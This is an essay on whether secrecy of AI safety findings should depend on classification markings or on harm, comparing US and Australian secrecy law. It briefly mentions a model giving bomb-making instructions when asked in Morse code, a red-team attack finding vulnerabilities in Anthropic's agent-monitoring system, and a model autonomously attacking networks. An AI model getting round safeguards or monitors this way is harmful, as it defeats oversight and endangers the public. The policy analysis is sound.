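# Should the confidentiality of AI safety findings depend on classification or on harm?

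## What counts as an AI safety finding, and two ways to keep it secret

An AI safety finding is evidence, from testing or studying an AI system, about whether the system could cause serious harm. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers produce such findings, often shortly before a company releases a new model. When a test shows that a model is dangerous, there has to be a rule for who may learn of it: the public, other developers, a regulator, or nobody beyond the people who ran the test.

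Secrecy rules come in two main kinds. A category-based rule applies because of a document's class or marking (such as "secret" or "company confidential"), regardless of what its release would do. A harm-based rule applies only if release causes, is likely to cause or is meant to cause a stated kind of damage. The choice matters for AI because a single test can produce both a warning the public could use and instructions for a criminal.

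### Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack or help make a weapon. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, also lists psychological manipulation and the ability to do AI research as capabilities worth testing for. Some evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring scheme. Others are uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave.

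When a model fails such a test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. So a finding of "no danger" is worth little to a reader who cannot see how the testers looked for danger.

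Developers test their own models, and several publish the results in model reports or system cards, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes. Governments also test models, through Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It changed its name to CAISSI in autumn 2026, and it has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

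Outside evaluators are people or organisations that test a developer's models without being its employees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get only "black-box" access, so they can send the model prompts and read its answers but cannot look inside it. They also tend to get days rather than weeks for the work. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that a developer would want to protect. For example, someone who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters finds out how to get round the filters. A developer can bind such a person with a non-disclosure agreement.

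An "embedded" evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company. The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

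What goes into the write-up varies a great deal. McCaslin and colleagues propose a common standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, and its six headings are a fair guide to what a full report on any dangerous capability would hold:

- the threat to which the test relates
- how the testers built and graded the test
- how they got the model to perform at its best (testers call this elicitation)
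- the model's scores
- a comparison with human performance
- what the testers conclude

They also accept that some details could help a malicious reader. They advise leaving those details out of the public version, giving them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and printing the third party's statement in the report.

### An example report in four layers

To illustrate the choice, this section uses a hypothetical report in which testers find that a new model can attack a company network on its own. In April 2026, AISI published a similar finding about an Anthropic model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table compares the layers of the hypothetical report with AISI's publication.

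| Layer | In the example report | In AISI's publication |
|---|---|---|
| A. Conclusion | The model can attack a company network with no human help | The model can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once it has network access |
| B. Success rates | How often the model succeeded, and how far it got when it failed | Full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts; on average 22 of 32 steps |
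| C. Test design | The mock network, the model's tools and budget, the elicitation methods, the scoring | An outline: a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human about 20 hours |
| D. Working attack | The steps and code that worked, in a form that someone else could reuse | Nothing |

Layer D needs no more description than that. Its defining feature is that a reader could act on it.

The layers partly depend on one another. AISI explained that its mock networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. If AISI had published its conclusion but kept the test design secret, readers would have missed this and might well have overestimated the danger.

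Proposals on AI disclosure often divide findings this way. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing the broad insights of risk models widely while reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a four-level scale that allows researchers to publish their evidence while withholding prompts, model weights or attack details. Both proposals base disclosure on a finding's content and give no role to classification markings.

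### How the two rules treat the conclusion and the attack

The distinction between the two kinds of rule comes from secrecy law, where it is much older than AI. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), which advises the government on legislation, set it out in a 2009 review of secrecy offences. The ALRC's *A harm-based approach* describes two ways to define an offence. One is to list protected categories of information, so that the prosecutor has to prove only that a document belongs to a category. The other is to cover only disclosures that harm an essential public interest, or are likely or intended to, so that the prosecutor also has to prove the harm, its likelihood or the intent.

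Australia's Criminal Code contains a category-based rule. Section 122.1 makes it a crime for an official to disclose anything the government has classified as Secret or Top Secret. Jake Blight, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, called this a "deemed harm" offence in *Secrecy Offences Review public hearing 25 March* (2024), because the law presumes harm from the kind of information and nobody has to prove it. In November 2024 the Australian government agreed to legislate to remove the classification part of this offence. As an example of a harm-based rule, the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) points to New Zealand, where it is an offence to pass on official information without authority if this is likely to endanger anyone's safety.

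Suppose a government institute wrote the example report and an official marked the whole document Secret. Under the category-based rule, an employee who tells a newspaper that the model can attack a company network commits the same offence as one who posts the working attack online. Under a harm-based rule about public safety, posting the attack is still an offence. Passing on the conclusion probably is not, because it gives attackers no method and gives the people who run networks a reason to check their defences. AISI used its own conclusion this way, following it with advice to organisations on updates, access controls and logging. The *Singapore Consensus* similarly says that a country or company may find it in its own interest to warn others that a system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, while methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

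Conversely, an engineer at a company might work out the attack and leave it in an unmarked notes file. A harm-based rule covers that file, but a rule that depends on marking does not. The company could close this gap by protecting a whole class of material, such as "all results of capability tests", but the rule would then again cover the bare conclusion along with everything else in the class.

That conclusion is only probable, though. McCaslin and colleagues warn of "attention hazards", where a publication does harm by drawing malicious people's attention to something they had not thought of trying. A harm-based rule allows that argument, so someone has to weigh it.

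The two approaches are also closer than their definitions suggest, because classification involves a judgement of harm too. Information is classified when an authorised official has marked it as secret at a set level under government rules, and in Australia the test for Top Secret is exceptionally grave harm to the national interest. The marking records one official's estimate of harm for the document as it stood that day. Participants in a roundtable for the INSLM's *Secrecy Review* (2024), led by Blight, said that a classification shows that an official assigned it at some stage, but does not settle what harm a disclosure would do. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is about whether that early estimate should bind everyone who comes later.

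### Trigger, decision-maker, timing and review

Debates about secrecy often conflate four questions: what triggers the duty to stay silent, who decides whether it applies, when they decide, and who can review the decision. The labels "category-based" and "harm-based" describe only the trigger.

Under a category-based rule, the official or company manager who applies the marking usually decides what stays secret. Under a harm-based rule, the person holding the document has to guess first whether disclosure would cause harm, and a prosecutor and a court may later disagree. Charnock and colleagues recommend another arrangement for embedded evaluators, in which the developer gets a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affect the report's conclusions.

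AI findings age quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed one of its two simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts and had failed to complete the other. By May AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. An assessment of harm based on the April scores was out of date within weeks. A working attack can also become much less dangerous once the owners of the affected software have fixed the flaw. A harm-based rule can account for such changes at the time of disclosure, whereas a Secret classification remains in place until someone removes it.

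Australian lawyers disagreed about what their existing law required. Blight reported that some submissions to his inquiry said the prosecutor must prove that an official had applied every classification in accordance with government policy. Others said the classification marking was enough and that a court should not review whether it was properly applied. With a harm-based offence, the court hears evidence about the damage and the defendant can contest it. Australia's federal prosecutors told the ALRC that this worried them, because giving evidence in open court about why a disclosure was harmful could do further harm. That objection is clearly strong when the disclosure is a working cyberattack, but weaker when it is a statement that a model is capable of one.

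Some combinations of answers make the two kinds of rule hard to tell apart. A nominally harm-based rule will work much like classification if an official alone decides what counts as harmful and no court may question the decision. Letting a judge throw out a marking that was never justified brings a category-based rule much closer to a test of harm. A reader needs all four answers to know how a secrecy rule would treat the example report.

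### The people whom the rules bind, and the sanctions

Five groups of people might hold some part of the example report, and they do not owe the same duties.

| Who | Usual source of the duty | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Government officials | Secrecy offences and public service rules | Prosecution, loss of clearance, dismissal |
| Contractors with a security clearance | Secrecy offences and their contract | Prosecution, loss of clearance, a contract claim |
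| Company staff | Their employment contract | Dismissal, a contract claim |
| Outside evaluators | A non-disclosure agreement | A contract claim |
| Journalists | The general criminal law | Prosecution |

People can move between rows when they obtain a security clearance, which is a government's permission to see classified information. The Decoder noted that CAISI's agreements with AI developers allow testing in classified environments, so an engineer who takes part may have duties to both an employer and the state over the same test result.

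The sanctions differ in severity and in who imposes them. Prosecution can end in prison. Blight gave the maximum for the Australian offence as seven years, or ten in aggravated cases, such as when the official holds a clearance. Loss of clearance is an administrative decision that shuts a person out of classified work, and dismissal is up to the employer. In a contract claim, the company asks a court for damages or to stop publication.

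These differences limit how far the legal argument for harm-based rules applies. The ALRC was writing about crimes. It thought a public servant's general duty of loyalty was too broad to be the basis of a criminal offence, and it wanted to reserve the criminal law for the more serious disclosures. Its argument doesn't rule out disciplining an employee for passing on a document marked confidential. At the INSLM roundtables, some participants thought administrative sanctions were sufficient for most unauthorised disclosures by officials. On that view, an official who leaked only the conclusion of the example report might deserve a reprimand or even dismissal, while leaking the working attack might deserve prison.

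Journalists have no such middle ground. They have no clearance to lose and no contract with the government or the developer, so the only question for them is when the criminal law should apply. The *Report on the impact on journalists of section 35P*, from an earlier Australian inquiry, called for insiders and outsiders to be treated separately under another secrecy offence. It counted the lack of an express harm requirement for journalists and other third parties among that offence's basic flaws. The Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Secrecy Review* (2024) takes the same approach to the Criminal Code. The government agreed that the offence for people outside government should no longer depend on classification markings, should still require actual harm, and should carry a maximum penalty about half of what an official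 would face for a comparable disclosure.

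## Rules that attach to classification

A law that punishes people for disclosing Secret documents is only as sound as the process for classifying them. In the United States, the rules for that process are public and come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026. That month, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the federal body that supervises classification, issued new appeal procedures under the order. Its director, Michael Thomas, announced them in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

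### How a document becomes Secret

Four conditions must all hold before anyone can classify a piece of information for the first time:

- An official with written authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or produced it, or had someone produce it.
- The information falls within one of eight permitted subjects.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

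The President, the Vice President, agency heads and named officials below them have the authority to classify information. Most of the eight subjects they can classify are predictable, such as military plans, intelligence sources and foreign relations. Three could easily cover an AI safety finding: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.

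The classification level depends on how much damage the classifying official expects. Confidential requires expected "damage", Secret "serious damage" and Top Secret "exceptionally grave damage". An official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. If the doubt is about whether to classify at all, the information stays unclassified.

The order also requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. Where the classified part is small, they should put it in a separate addendum if they can. An official who followed these rules would probably mark the example report's working attack as Secret, and perhaps parts of the test design, but might struggle to describe any damage from disclosing the conclusion alone. So the earlier case, in which telling a newspaper the conclusion was the same offence as posting the attack, could arise only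 if an official marked the whole report without separating its parts.

Markings then pass from one document to the next. Anyone who extracts, summarises or paraphrases classified information must carry the marking over, and needs no authority to classify to do so. The same applies to anyone who uses a classification guide, an agency's list of which facts on a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. A new document that draws on several sources takes the longest classification period among them. Agencies had more than two thousand guides in use when President Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). If an agency's guide had the entry "ability of AI models to attack networks: Secret", analysts would put that marking on every later report on the subject, including its conclusions, without asking what harm a given sentence could do.

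The official who classifies information sets a date or event at which it is automatically declassified, although other laws may still allow the government to withhold it. If the official sets no earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25 for sensitive material. For a working cyberattack, the order would let the official choose "when the software's owner has fixed the flaw" as the event, which would suit it well. The ten-year default would be too long, given that AISI's scores for Claude Mythos Preview were out of date within weeks.

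Finally, the order prohibits officials from classifying information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. These bans are limited because they depend on the official's purpose. If government testers overlooked a dangerous capability, an official may not classify the later report to hide their mistake. But the official may classify it because the attack would help an enemy, even if this also hides the mistake.

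### Who judges the harm, and when

Like the current order, the White House's *Executive Order 12356* (1982) barred officials from classifying information unless they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. Under the current order, an executive official makes that judgement before anyone knows who might disclose the information or why. The official considers only "damage to the national security", which means harm to national defence or foreign relations. If hospitals could use a warning about a model to protect their networks, the official would not weigh that benefit when deciding whether to classify the warning.

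Officials weigh the benefits of disclosure rarely, and only after the information has been classified. In "exceptional cases," an agency head or senior official may declassify information because the public interest in it outweighs the expected damage. The White House left this decision to the official's discretion and gave nobody a right to have a court review it.

The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of information supplied in confidence by a foreign government would do damage, which is a form of deemed harm. If Britain's AISI confidentially gave its American counterpart a finding about a model, the American official would start by presuming that a leak would be damaging, even if the finding was general and AISI would have been content to publish it a month later.

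People with authorised access can challenge a marking they think is wrong, and agencies must protect them from retribution for doing so. Final appeals go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), made up of experts and senior officials, which also hears appeals from members of the public whose declassification requests were refused. ISOO's director can separately order an agency to declassify information if its classification violates the order. All these reviewers belong to the executive branch. The information remains classified while an agency appeals to the President, so an employee who is right about a bad marking must still keep the information secret until the process ends.

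### What a prosecutor has to prove

Breaking the order can cost an official a job or access to classified information, but it is not automatically a crime. Mulligan and Elsea (2023) explained to Congress in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* that no single statute criminalises every unauthorised disclosure of protected government information. A 2001 bill would have come close. It would have punished officials and contractors with up to three years in prison for disclosing classified information, according to Elsea (2002) in *Protection of National Security Information*. Instead, separate statutes cover particular disclosures, and two of them treat classification markings differently.

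Section 798 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, bases liability on the category of information disclosed. It covers information about codes, ciphers or communications intelligence (the interception of other people's messages) that a government agency has specifically designated for restricted distribution for national security reasons. A prosecutor must prove that the disclosure was knowing and wilful, but not that it did or could do damage. The maximum sentence is ten years. Few AI safety findings would qualify, though a test showing that a model could break a government's cipher might, if an agency had designated the result for restricted distribution.

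Section 793, in the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter, comes from the Espionage Act of 1917. It carries the same maximum penalty but covers documents and information "relating to the national defense". A classification marking is neither necessary nor sufficient for the section to apply. The statute does not define national defence, so judges have had to work out the term's limits.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the problem in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid a man named Salich for the contents of more than fifty naval intelligence reports, mostly about Japanese activities in the United States. The defendants argued that a broad reading of the law would make it a crime to send a foreign government published reports on food production or civil aviation. As Mulligan and Elsea recount, the Court kept the broad reading and held that the law's requirements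 about the defendant's state of mind made it definite enough.

Later courts added a modest harm test. In the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Dedeyan* (1978), the trial judge had told the jury that disclosure must be "potentially damaging" to national defence or possibly useful to an enemy. Samuel Morison was tried for giving classified satellite photographs to the military publisher Jane's. His jurors had to decide whether the information was still "closely held" given earlier leaks, and whether disclosure could damage the United States or help a foreign power, according to The Washington Post's *Morison Convicted of Spying, Stealing Navy Documents* (1985). They convicted him after six hours. An appeals court upheld the verdict and ruled that the law can apply to people who give information to the press, according to the Knight Institute's summary, *United States v. Morison* (1988).

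In 2007, the judge in *United States v. Rosen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, wrote that classified information and national defence information may not coincide. Prosecutors had accused Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, lobbyists without security clearances, of passing on what officials had told them. Information counts under section 793 only if the government holds it closely and its disclosure could be damaging. According to the opinion, a classification marking is evidence of this but doesn't settle it.

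This harm requirement is weaker than it may sound, because either potential damage or potential advantage to a foreign nation is enough to meet it. The classification marking can also serve as evidence. Mulligan and Elsea cite a 2012 ruling in the case of John Kiriakou, a former government employee, under which the marking largely shows that someone trained in the system had reason to believe disclosure could be damaging.

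The statute also makes an odd distinction between documents and speech. Congress added the words "reason to believe" in 1950 and attached them to "information" but not to documents, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia explained in *United States v. Rosen* (2006). A prosecutor therefore has to prove an extra element against an official who tells a reporter what the example report says, but not against one who hands over the report itself.

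In either case, a jury would have to consider what the information could do. Prosecutors would have little trouble making their case over the working attack, but more over the conclusion, especially if the developer had already announced something similar. The Australian offence based on Secret and Top Secret markings does not allow a defendant to argue about what the information could do.

### When a company's own finding can be classified

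If a developer tests its own model with its own staff and money and writes the example report, no American official can classify the report, because the government does not own or control it and did not produce or commission it. This holds even if the report describes a capability more dangerous than anything in a Top Secret file. Apart from the nuclear exception below, the report's secrecy then depends on the company's own rules and contracts.

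The answer can change once the government is involved:

- **The developer works under a government contract or grant.** Findings it produces for the government meet the ownership condition. If the developer thinks a result needs classification, it has to protect the result and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.
- **A government institute tests the model.** The government produces the finding, so an official can classify it if the other conditions hold.
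- **The developer gives the government its own results.** Here the order is less clear. An agency could plausibly say that it controls its copy, but the order does not define "control", and it is hard to see how classifying the agency's copy would bind the company's original.

The last two situations are likely to become more common. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, as described in McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

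As a result, the same fact can be Secret in a government assessment and unclassified in the developer's files. Suppose a company finds that its model can attack a network unaided. Government testers later find the same thing, and an official marks their report Secret. The company may still publish its own finding, but that does not make the government's report public. Under the order, even a leak of identical information does not automatically declassify the report, and presumably neither would the company's announcement.

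This lets the developer control what the public hears. If it published only its milder results, officials who had seen worse ones could not contradict it without disclosing classified information. They might not even be able to confirm that the government had run a test, since an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is classified.

It also creates a practical problem for an engineer with a clearance who has seen both reports. Classification rules let the engineer repeat the company's result but not paraphrase the government's, and the two may be almost the same sentence. The engineer would want dated records showing that the company's finding came first. A developer that expects to publish likewise has reason to finish its own tests before its staff attend a classified briefing.

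Section 793 does not close the gap, because courts have required that the government hold the information closely. That is hard to say of a result in a private company's files.

### Nuclear findings

Nuclear information is the exception to the ownership condition. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate class of secret called Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it in revised form. The class covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the class. No official has to mark the data. The government holds that such data is "born secret", meaning it is Restricted Data from the moment someone creates it, even if its creator is a private citizen who has never seen a government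 file. *Executive Order 13526* leaves the handling of Restricted Data to the 1954 Act, so the order's expiry dates do not apply.

The government tested this position in court in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and said he had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that it still contained Restricted Data, and in March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He considered the likely harm as well as the category, and concluded that the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster.

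In September, while the appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, containing similar information. The government dropped its case and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret as soon as they exist, so the doctrine's reach remains uncertain.

If an AI developer's engineers got a model to produce accurate details of a nuclear weapon's design, the output would be Restricted Data under the government's interpretation of the law, even if no official had requested or seen it. The scores could also be sensitive, because a public list of which answers were correct would confirm facts about weapon design, even if the model had guessed each answer. A general statement that the model failed a safety test on nuclear weapons reveals much less and would probably be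 safe to publish. No comparable statute makes cyber or biological findings secret from the moment they are created.

The main criminal provisions on Restricted Data also have a harm element, as the table shows, but a lesser offence for government employees and contractors does not.

| Law | Does it depend on a government designation? | What must the prosecutor prove about harm? | Does it reach a company's own finding? |
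|---|---|---|---|
| Section 798 | Yes | Nothing, for an ordinary disclosure | Only if an agency has designated it and it concerns codes or communications intelligence |
| Section 793 | No, but a marking is evidence | Potential damage, or potential advantage to a foreign nation | Probably not, unless the government holds it closely |
| Atomic Energy Act (main offences) | No | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will be used that way | Yes, on the government's reading |

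### The case for relying on the marking

People who handle a marked document can see its classification level, the official responsible, the reason for classification and the expiry date. They don't have to predict what a hostile reader might do with the contents. Section 793 shows the risk of relying on such predictions. Rosen and Weissman argued that it was too vague to tell them what was illegal. The judge rejected their challenge but noted that critics had long called the provisions confusing, even impenetrable. A Supreme Court justice had described part of the section as "singularly opaque".

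The advantage is greatest for written documents, because someone who hears about a finding in conversation sees no marking. Under the order, information with a classification level remains classified even if the other required markings are missing, so a holder may be unable to see who classified it or for how long.

Rules that attach to classification can spare prosecutors from presenting evidence of damage in open court. Of the arguments for such rules, this one matters most directly to prosecutors, as the Rosen case shows. The government had to prove that its information was potentially damaging, so the contents were central to the trial. The two sides disputed how to present about 38 government documents, 8 public documents and 22 recordings. Prosecutors proposed showing the secrets to the jury but not to the public. Witnesses would have used codes such as "Country A", and the public would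 have heard static during the classified parts of recordings. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia refused because this would have closed much of the trial and hampered the defence. Prosecutors abandoned the case in 2009.

A category-based offence would have avoided most of that dispute, but the jury would no longer decide whether the disclosure was dangerous, which is the question a defendant who leaked only a warning would most want it to answer. The judge in Rosen also pointed out that the statute on classified evidence gives trial judges no power to second-guess a decision to classify. If the offence depended only on the marking, no one at the trial could correct a bad marking.

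The remaining argument is that pieces of information that are harmless separately may reveal something dangerous together, and a person who holds one piece cannot know what the others are. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional connection that itself meets the standards for classification. AI evaluations could well produce such cases. A success rate, a tool budget and a description of the mock network might each be harmless but together show an attacker which setup gets the best performance from a model.

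This is a good reason to give some weight to the judgement of an official who can see all the pieces. But the argument is easily applied too broadly, because almost any fact could be part of some larger picture. The order sets a narrower test, under which the individual items must not reveal the connection and the official must still be able to describe the damage from revealing it.

### Overclassification

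The main objection to all this is that officials classify far too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior security official at the Defense Department, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. These estimates are among the best known, but they are experienced readers' impressions rather than measurements, and they are about twenty years old. Still, even if both were twice the true figure, a large share of markings would be wrong.

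Congress responded with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Executive Order 13526's safeguards include regular training on overclassification and periodic reviews of agencies' classification guides. On paper, it also provides for sanctions against officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information in violation of its rules.

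Officials have an incentive to overclassify, which works against these safeguards. If they leave something dangerous unmarked and it gets out, everyone can see the error, whereas the people with most reason to object to an unnecessary marking can't read the document. Copying markings makes this worse, since one cautious decision in a guide can determine the status of thousands of later documents whose writers have no authority to depart from it.

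According to the most recent official figures, from ISOO, the panel that hears appeals over classification markings had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. More than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline for an initial response or a final decision. Thomas said the panel's work includes secrets "which the government has endeavored to keep too long". With this backlog, a wrong marking can last a long time even after someone has challenged it. The backlog doesn't show how many markings are wrong, since the panel may uphold many of them.

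Delay matters more for AI findings than for most of what the panel sees. A historian can still use a diplomatic cable that arrives five years late, but a network operator who waits five months to learn what a new model can do may get the warning after the attack, and by then developers will probably have released several stronger models. The ISOO reforms, which include grouping similar appeals and sending neglected cases back to agencies, may shorten the queue. For a safety finding, though, the first decision is likely to be the one that counts. The official who makes it has to describe the damage from releasing the finding but has no duty to consider the damage from keeping it secret.

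## Rules that attach to harm

Australia has debated since 2008 whether leaking a government document should be a crime because of the kind of document it is or because of the damage the leak does. Three official reviews have examined the question, and a bill introduced in April 2026 would stop classification markings from determining whether a leak is a crime. In Britain, prosecutors have had to prove damage since 1989 for most leaks by officials outside the intelligence services, but the country's law reformers have proposed dropping that requirement.

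### The Australian proposal of 2009

When the ALRC began its inquiry, the main Australian secrecy offence was section 70 of the Crimes Act 1914. Officials broke it by disclosing anything they had a duty not to disclose. The section did not set out that duty, so prosecutors had to find it in another statute, in public service regulations or possibly in an employment contract. The ALRC found 506 secrecy provisions in 176 pieces of legislation, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament.

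The ALRC used the case of Tjanara Goreng Goreng, an official who worked on Indigenous policy, to show how broadly the section applies. She had sent her daughter three documents on Indigenous rights to help with a school essay. She had also forwarded work emails to a payroll officer at a community administration, after removing the "confidential" marking from one of them. A jury convicted her, and the court released her on a three-year good behaviour bond and ordered her to pay $2,000.

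Part of the case against her rested on a regulation that did mention harm. It barred disclosures that could foreseeably prejudice "the effective working of government", a test so loose that it excludes very little. Her department told the ALRC that prosecutors would have struggled to get the same result under the ALRC's proposed offence. The department meant this as a criticism, but a main purpose of a harm-based rule is to keep cases like a school essay out of the criminal courts.

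The ALRC's proposed offence covered a disclosure only if it did one of the following, or was reasonably likely or intended to:

- damage Australia's security, defence or international relations
- prejudice the prevention, investigation or punishment of crime
- endanger someone's life or physical safety
- prejudice the protection of public safety

An earlier draft also listed harm to personal privacy and to business affairs. If an official revealed that a named company's model had failed a safety test, the company might well lose customers, but because harm to business affairs was dropped, that loss alone would not make the disclosure a crime under the general offence.

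The ALRC accepted that intelligence agencies needed offences without a harm test, because their information is sensitive and their staff have special duties. It allowed that a few other bodies, such as the tax office and the statistics bureau, might justify similar offences for narrowly defined categories of information. It reasoned that harm is implicit in the disclosure in those settings. A general offence needs a harm test because it applies to every official and all government information, much of which is harmless.

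### The offences Australia passed in 2018

In 2018, Parliament replaced section 70 with Part 5.6 of the Criminal Code, which applies a harm test to only some of the new offences. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Review of Secrecy Offences in Part 5.6 of the Criminal Code 1995* (2024) counts 11 offences, nine for current and former officials (including contractors) and two for everyone else. The table shows the four main provisions as they stood before any reform.

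| Provision | Whom it binds | What makes the disclosure criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122.1 | Officials | The information belongs to a category called "inherently harmful" |
| Section 122.2 | Officials | The disclosure harms Australia's interests, or will or is likely to |
| Section 122.4 | Officials | Another law imposed a duty not to disclose the information |
| Section 122.4A | Everyone else | The information is Secret or Top Secret, or the disclosure does a stated kind of harm |

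"Inherently harmful" information is security classified information, anything an intelligence agency obtained or produced in connection with its functions, or information about a law enforcement agency's operations, capabilities, technologies, methods or sources. The seven-year maximum applies to both intentional and reckless disclosure. Other dealings with the information, such as copying it, carry up to three years.

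Sections 122.1 and 122.2 overlap, which weakens the harm test. If an official leaks a document marked Secret, a prosecutor can rely on either the document's classification or the leak's effects, and has little reason to choose the effects, which are harder to prove. Section 122.2 therefore matters mainly for information outside the listed categories.

Nobody knows how the courts would have applied these rules. The INSLM's *Secrecy Offences* (2024) reports that there had been no prosecutions under Part 5.6 by June 2024, although media organisations had complained of a chilling effect on their work.

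### Blight's case against the marking

In his 2024 review, summarised in the INSLM's *Secrecy Offences*, Jake Blight found that the main deemed harm offence was uncertain, unreasonably broad and inconsistent with the rule of law. His most important recommendation was that a classification marking should no longer be an element of any offence in Part 5.6.

One of Blight's reasons concerns who gets to define a crime. Australia's classification rules are a government policy, not a statute. In LSJ Online's 2026 interview *Strong laws and a free press*, he pointed out that the Department of Home Affairs can change the policy at any time. He added that tens of thousands of officials apply the markings "with no record of reasons". The markings are meant to tell colleagues how to store a document, but they also end up determining who can go to prison.

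He also found that the offence gave prosecutors less certainty than it appeared to. It covered information that someone had classified "in accordance with" the policy, and not everything stamped Secret would qualify. According to his report, as quoted by the Parliamentary Library, a prosecutor would probably need evidence that disclosure could be expected to cause serious or grave damage. The main attraction of the category-based rule was that prosecutors would not have to prove damage, so this finding badly weakens the practical case for it.

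Parliament could have closed the gap by making the marking conclusive. But according to the INSLM, legal academics at one of Blight's roundtables questioned whether this would fit with the part of Australia's constitution that protects the role of the courts. Parliament had instead required the Attorney-General, a minister in the government whose information had leaked, to certify that the information was appropriately classified before a case could go ahead.

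Blight would still let a jury hear about the marking. A defendant who passed on a document stamped Top Secret would find it hard to deny they were aware of a risk, so the stamp could help prove recklessness. American courts use markings similarly under section 793.

He would also have kept deemed harm for a few kinds of information:

- intelligence itself, and the operations, capabilities, technologies, methods and sources that agencies use to obtain or communicate it
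- the technologies, capabilities and methods that police use for special electronic surveillance powers
- under the intelligence agencies' own statutes, the identities of certain staff and agents, and information about assessing people for the highest security clearance

When he considered a replacement for section 122.4, he set out the general principle that deemed harm should cover only a very narrow category of information whose disclosure "always, or almost always" does significant harm to an essential public interest. Dangerous capability evaluations as a class would fail that test, because governments and companies publish many of the results themselves. A category limited to working attacks on software that nobody has fixed might pass.

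### The government's answer and the 2026 bill

Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, announced in *Government response to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor's Secrecy Review* (2024) that the government had accepted 12 of Blight's 15 recommendations in full or in principle. According to the detailed response from the Attorney-General's Department, however, the government agreed to one of those 12 only in part.

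The government accepted the recommendation on markings but only "noted" Blight's narrower definition of inherently harmful intelligence information, arguing that the change would expose categories of information whose disclosure would do harm. It also refused to narrow the separate offences in the intelligence agencies' own statutes, because it believed that their staff hold a unique position of trust and should face stricter rules than other officials.

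A bill followed on 1 April 2026. It would remove security classified information from the "inherently harmful" category and stop treating a Secret or Top Secret marking as enough to convict someone outside government. For these outsiders, the security provisions would instead require serious damage to Australia's security or defence, or to an intelligence agency's operations, capabilities, technologies, methods or sources. The maximum sentence under those provisions would fall from five years to three. The bill would also repeal the offence that outsiders can commit by possessing or copying protected information.

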